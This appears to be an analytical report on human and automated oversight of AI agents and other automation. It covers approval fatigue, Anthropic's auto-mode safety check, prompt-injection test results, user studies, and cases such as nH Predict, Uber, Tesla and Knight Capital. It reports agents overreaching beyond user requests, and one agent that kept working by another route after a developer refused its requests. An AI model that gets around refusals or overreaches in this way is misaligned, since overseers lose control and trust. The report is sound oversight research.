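People's settings are better evidence that they tire of approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check, which matters when judging whether the check is an improvement.

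### The planted dangerous command

Anthropic ran a planted-error test to find out what people miss. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

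The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Adding a person who behaved like these testers would therefore have made almost no difference to safety on this test.

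The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer lacked this kind of measurement. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them fastest. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation, but it accounts for the smaller part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, which regular breaks would not have fixed.

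Developers might do better in their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone who knows she is in a test environment might reasonably think that no command there can hurt anybody. A developer would also recognise the name of her company's main database. But developers might do worse for other reasons, because people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers had no deadline from an employer. These differences make 13.6% a poor estimate of the catch rate in any particular company, though they would have to be enormous to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

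Anthropic also sells the product, chose what to test and benefits if users let its agents run for longer. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which reduces the risk of bias, but the commands were "clearly" dangerous and probably resembled what Anthropic had built the check to stop, whereas real cases are less clear. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

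In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Users have an advantage over the check here because they know what they meant, but the planted-command test hardly measured this advantage.

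### How often the check blocks safe actions

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the planted-command test. Anthropic's August article doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked safe actions, so the comparison between them is incomplete.

The earlier article partly fills the gap. Among 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. If it catches 83% of dangerous actions, it stops more dangerous actions than safe ones whenever the share of dangerous actions is above

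0.004 / (0.83 + 0.004) ≈ 0.5%,

or about one in 200. Real agents probably attempt dangerous actions less often than that, so most blocks may well be mistakes. But the mistakes are cheap, because the agent usually just tries another way. Suppose a wrong block costs one minute and a missed dangerous action costs a working day of 480 minutes. The check then saves time overall if more than about one action in 100,000 is dangerous.

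These figures come from an early version of the check, used by Anthropic's own staff. The company has since made the check stricter in some respects, which could have raised the number of wrong blocks. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. This figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones, so it shows neither that the check is useful nor that it avoids slowing people down, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of both.

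### Comparing users who chose their own mode

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

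These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the order seen among flagged sessions. Anthropic could settle which mode has the higher rate by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each.

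Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval, and that riskier work would make manual sessions look more dangerous regardless of the prompts' effect. Companies that adopt auto mode early may also have better backups and more experienced staff.

The same problem affects Anthropic's figure for output. Among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could well increase output, but enthusiastic users of agents probably ship more code in any mode. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. A company with many developers could measure the mode's effect much better by assigning it at random for a month.

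### The new default and the remaining 11%

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had set another default could keep it, and large organisations had more time to decide. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It argued that approval prompts catch few problems, that people switch them off anyway, and that an agent can work for hours if it doesn't have to wait for answers. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

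The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. If each dangerous action has an independent 11% chance of passing, an agent that attempts ten will get at least one through about 69% of the time. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

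Anthropic commissioned outside tests. The safety company Apollo Research ran simulated attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts, ten at each of 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If each scenario is counted once, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios.

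Most of this resistance came from the models. With the check turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked fewer attacks on its own, and the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the success rate from 19% to about 6%. So the test supports Anthropic's claim about the whole product, but provides little evidence of how much the check contributes.

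### An experiment in which people refused more

People did far better at refusing an agent's requests in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The experiment's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through one simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

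One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Members of a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
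| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, although after correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from approving every action was statistically significant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. All the requests for private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate request, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People who set their own rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

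Yan cannot say why this group approved so much. One possible reason is that the prompts omitted actions participants had already ruled out with "never", so the remaining requests went to more permissive people. Yan also added participants to this group later, not by random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

In the second group, the AI model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the task needed. As in Anthropic's test, the weak point was the person's final decision.

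The 60% catch rate in the first group is still more than four times Anthropic's 13.6%. Several differences between the designs could account for this:

- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People miss a larger share of rare targets.
- Yan's prompts described the consequences in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do.
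- Supervising the assistant was the only job Yan's participants had. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task.
- Yan's participants had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which probably put them on guard.
- A purchase nobody asked for is easy to have an opinion about, even if it does little harm.

The kind of action being approved also matters. When participants approved every action themselves, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Nobody can tell from these two experiments how much each difference contributes. The second difference is the easiest to act on for a provider, which could repeat the planted-command test with a plain description beside each command.

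In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action wrongly refused about 6% of the ones their task needed. At a catch rate of 60%, they would block more wanted actions than unwanted ones if fewer than about 9% of the agent's actions were overreach. Overreach made up 39% of actions in the experiment's simulated day, but a real assistant that overreached in even 9% of its actions would soon lose its customers.

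### Defects that look fine

Overseeing an agent involves judging what it produces as well as approving its actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

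Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, and asking the agent to "check the code" might not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

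Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates how much time careful checking adds. Still, a developer with a target for finished tasks has an obvious reason to check less carefully.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. The overall catch rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

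Professional developers seem to trust passing tests as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Some treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses any error the tests don't cover.

### Developers in a hurry

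Surveys can show whether working developers recognise these problems in themselves, but not how many errors they miss. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of 18 people interviewed separately said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a three-hour deadline.

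Another interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Oversight conflicts with performance here because each prompt uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

About three-quarters of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People also worried less about a deletion when they had a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt should state whether the user can undo the action and how. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may have approved because they were tired or running late.

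Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference well within chance. A developer can read all the finished code without learning that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

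The volume of code also makes careful review harder. In the same survey, 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Half both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They made this adjustment because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Telling developers about the dangers is therefore probably not enough to change their habits.

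### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues think the design of agents causes much of this. Users have to get their own work done and also supervise the agent doing it, while keeping up with more text than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim, following Bainbridge, that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

They also describe a loop that could make matters worse. A developer might train an agent on users' approvals, treating each as a sign that the action was good. Because tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then review the agent's actions more superficially, and their approvals go back into training, so the problem can grow without anyone intending it. The loop is a hypothesis, but its first step looks realistic,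 given that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiments so far don't give either view much support. In the silent-defect study, the share of defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. This suggests that people can learn to check better, at least within an afternoon and with feedback that most jobs don't provide. The decline in Anthropic's test suggests the opposite, but it occurred within single sessions, so it shows tiredness rather than a lasting loss of skill, which would take months to measure.

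Their remedies include breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and planted errors that trigger a rest when a reviewer misses them. They would also separate the overseer from the person who benefits when the agent finishes. This would address a conflict of interest that better prompts cannot fix, but it requires paying a second person. Tracking how quickly people approve actions could reveal fading attention, though they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game it.

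Anthropic and its critics agree that constant approval prompts fail. An automated check removes some of the user's remaining involvement, which should worry anyone who accepts Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. But a user who approves 97% of requests, many without reading them, gets little practice from the prompts.

### Plans, undo and irreversible actions

If people can give proper attention to only a few decisions, agents should be designed to ask them only about the ones that matter. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, and requiring explicit approval only before consequential steps. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve irreversible actions.

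Reviewing a plan lets a user decide on many actions at once, and she knows better than anyone what she wants. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they engage with them. But a good plan can still go wrong in execution. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for tasks such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In later tests, people who accepted wrong answers often did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

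The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Saving time without losing accuracy is also useful, if the added confidence doesn't lead people to check less.

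Undo instead lets the agent proceed and protects the user afterwards. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so these shares probably overstate how often misuse ends badly.

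The proposed remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Oversight and performance did not conflict in these tests, but the final review still depends on the user recognising a bad change, and the silent-defect study gives reason to doubt that users can.

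A file system cannot undo a leak once an agent has sent a password to a stranger. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports. Payments, emails and changes to other companies' systems can be just as hard to reverse. Approval prompts make the most sense for these kinds of actions.

Asking only about irreversible actions would also make each prompt more likely to matter. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, of which ten are irreversible and two of those are dangerous. If it asks only about the irreversible ones, the user sees ten prompts instead of 500, and 20% of them concern dangerous actions instead of 0.4%. Research on rare targets and the decline in Anthropic's test suggest that both changes would help users catch a larger share of dangerous actions. A provider could check this by planting one dangerous command among ten prompts for some testers and among 500 for others.

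A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting around it. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to. The researchers propose separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach, so that a user who stops an agent from reading a password file can also rule out anything that needs the password.

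## Lawsuits and accident investigations

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over staff targets, pay rules and emails that it would not give a researcher. An accident investigator can reconstruct where an operator was looking in the seconds before a crash. Lawsuits and investigations are therefore the best evidence of how companies put pressure on reviewers, including who set their targets and what happened to them if they disagreed with the system.

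Lawsuits and accident investigations start from cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often performance goals put pressure on human oversight. The documents also differ in weight as evidence. A complaint contains the plaintiffs' factual allegations. A US judge generally assumes these are true when deciding whether a case may go ahead, so a decision to let it proceed doesn't prove them. Accident investigators and juries make findings, but only about one event at a time.

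### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' stays in the nursing facilities where they recover after leaving hospital. The naviHealth tool nH Predict compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay.

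Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's estate sued in November 2023, and other patients and families have joined the case. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off coverage. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken had the fractures, that it received appeals on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies almost everything else.

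The reported staff target matters most for oversight. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that naviHealth had an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Employees said they had to follow the projections almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. The Hospitalist reports that the complaint also alleges the company disciplined staff who departed from the projections. No court has ruled on whether this happened.

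A target like this could put great pressure on staff without dictating any single decision. Suppose a naviHealth employee looks after 100 patients, each with a projected stay of 16.6 days, for a total of 1,660 days. If the target applies to the total, she can exceed the projection by about 17 days. One patient who needs three more weeks than projected would put her over that limit, and she would have to end other patients' stays earlier than projected to meet the target.

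### The company's account of the tool

UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use it for patients already in a nursing facility:

1. nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay and what help she will need afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. The coordinator can choose other dates.
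3. On each date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.
4. The medical director, who is a physician, applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. Its spokesperson had earlier described the predicted lengths of stay as "estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

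This account and the reported target could both be true. Even if a physician signs every denial, the tool can influence when a case reaches her. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage a week before one reviewed on day 24. A coordinator about to miss a target has a reason to schedule reviews early and to refer doubtful cases instead of approving them. The physician might never see the prediction, even though it helped determine which cases she received. An inspector who asked only whether a physician made the final decision would miss this influence.

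There is also some evidence that physicians saw the prediction. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found, in records from another insurer that used naviHealth, that a medical director had cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for care. The denial followed two days later. This one case shows that a physician used the estimate as an argument, but not that the estimate decided the outcome or that the same thing happened to UnitedHealth's own members.

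### The order on staff incentives

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court has to determine whether the company kept that promise. It will not decide whether Lokken needed more care, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not establish how often nH Predict was wrong.

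The two sides then disputed which documents UnitedHealth had to produce. The company had offered records on how it evaluated medical directors but not coordinators. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, required performance, pay and disciplinary records for both groups, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth began using the tool for its members in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after that date. The company must also hand over documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and on any savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that it must identify the staff involved in denials for a sample of 300 members.

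The court did not order UnitedHealth to disclose nH Predict's source code, data or rules, because it was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense if the question is who made the decisions, since source code can't show whether a nurse was afraid of missing her target. But it makes the case less likely to reveal how accurate the predictions were. The court left open whether the tool made coverage decisions.

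The case is still far from a verdict. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a rate filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed this, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Under the earlier timetable in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but both dates may be pushed back.

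### What denial and appeal rates can show

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, its first full year with naviHealth managing them. Such figures from outside the lawsuit are often quoted as proof that the algorithm fails, but the increase doesn't show the effect of the software alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict did not decide admissions.

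The Senate staff also obtained minutes about another UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those a person had to review. In early tests, staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The tool may have helped staff find such evidence, but it may also have encouraged them to look for reasons to refuse. Independent doctors would have to reread the same cases to find out which explanation was right.

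The best-known figure in the nH Predict case, a 90% error rate, comes from the complaint, as Potter explains. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate among the other 99,800 denials is unknown, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

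Newer data narrow the range only slightly. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Across 19 insurers, patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical society for nursing-home care. Insurers reversed about 17% of all denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share of wrong denials would be 99%. The bail records have the same problem of missing outcomes.

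Even the lower figure is bad for a process in which people are supposed to check each denial, though some appeals may have succeeded because they included new documents. According to the American Hospital Association, naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. Of the naviHealth denials that patients or providers appealed, 97% were overturned.

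UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews in May 2023, a year before these data. If so, the reversed denials can't have resulted from reviewers deferring to that tool. Cost targets or strict criteria could cause wrong denials without any algorithm, in which case removing the algorithm wouldn't help. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked the company what it had done since October 2025 to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing its clinicians. They also asked for records on the whole approval process, which are more likely to show what caused the denials.

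### Cigna's batch denials and California's response

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over how little time its doctors spent on each decision. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let the doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

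PxDx checks a patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna covers a given test or treatment. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care because it runs after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. Time records are much stronger evidence here than in the nH Predict case because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. They show that the doctors did not examine individual files, but not how many of the denials were wrong.

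California responded to concerns about such systems with SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. It lets health insurers use software to review whether care is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not base its decision solely on data about a group of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

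A doctor who denied care under this law after one second would struggle to claim to have considered the patient's history, so regulators could use time stamps as evidence. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't forbid insurers from rewarding staff for agreeing with the software. It also would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

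### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected her |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification of her, and discarded her earlier movements each time |
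| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was likely and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. A test car that brakes hard for a plastic bag gives a poor ride and could cause a crash behind it. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

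The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but achievable on a dry road, it would have slowed to roughly 17 mph over the same distance. The car was a Volvo that Uber had converted, and it came with emergency braking that Uber switched off while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

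These choices left a single operator as the backup. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

A designer who suppresses an automatic response to avoid false alarms relies on a person to catch the real hazards. That can be reasonable if the designer knows how often the person catches them. Uber could have measured this on a closed track by staging hazards the car would not brake for, or by watching its recordings. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

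The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Green feared a similar result from human oversight, in which the person at the end of the process takes the blame for other people's choices.

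After the crash, Uber removed the delay, put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The investigation can't show how much each change helped, and it covers only one company's test programme. But few other sources show so clearly how reducing false alarms can leave a system dependent on a backup that nobody has tested.

### Tesla's attention checks

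Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its Autopilot system, whereas Uber could choose, train and supervise its operators. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car originally checked this only by measuring whether the driver applied a slight force to the steering wheel, which a driver can do while reading a message. Tesla later added a camera that watches the driver.

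In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more warnings and stricter checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

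NHTSA immediately opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. These crash counts don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they leave out the trips on which it prevented a crash. Tesla's published figures don't show this either. In them, cars using Autopilot travel much further between crashes than other cars, but people mostly use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

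A jury considered one of these crashes in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the car's automatic speed control.

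In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury found that the company shared responsibility for how McGee used its system, even though he had every control he needed and nobody disputed that he should have been watching the road. A provider therefore can't assume that a driver's ability to override the system will protect the provider in court. People can also override a protection by accident. McGee was reaching for a phone while pressing the accelerator, and had not decided that the car should stop braking for obstacles. Tests of an override should include people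 who trigger it without meaning to.

The verdict binds only the parties, and another jury could reach a different one in a similar crash. The jury also didn't determine which attention check would have kept McGee's eyes on the road. Tesla could test this by randomly assigning different versions of the check to cars in its fleet and comparing how long drivers look away.

### Knight Capital and the stop control

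On 1 August 2012, the trading system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes while staff tried and failed to stop it. The system was conventional automation, with fixed rules and no machine learning. The failure is still one of the clearest examples of what a stop control needs, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a detailed account of it in 2013.

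Knight had installed new software on its order-sending system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software accidentally reactivated it. The old code was supposed to send small orders to the market until it had filled a customer's larger one, but it could no longer detect when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending small orders. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

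Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's tool for monitoring its positions raised no automatic alarm and depended entirely on people watching it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the system from sending more orders.

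Knight also had no adequate procedure for staff to follow in such an incident. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. Someone with clear authority to disconnect the firm from the market could have stopped the losses before anyone understood the cause. That person needs to know in advance that the decision is hers, because disconnecting a broker also halts its legitimate business, and an employee who does so over a minor fault might expect her manager to blame her.

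The team's first attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old code to run on those as well. A rehearsal on a test system could have shown them that going back to the old version was dangerous and how long it took to stop everything.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent reschedule its appointments. The clinic could authorize the duty manager to stop the agent, and could have the agent pause automatically if it moves more than 30 appointments in an hour. In a practice run, the clinic might find that the stop button prevents new changes but still lets the agent's last 50 text messages go out to patients.

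### Stop rules for trading

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already covered this kind of failure. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have safeguards that automatically block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. The broker must keep these safeguards under its direct control and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million, in the agency's first case under the rule. Knight would probably have lost far less if it had complied.

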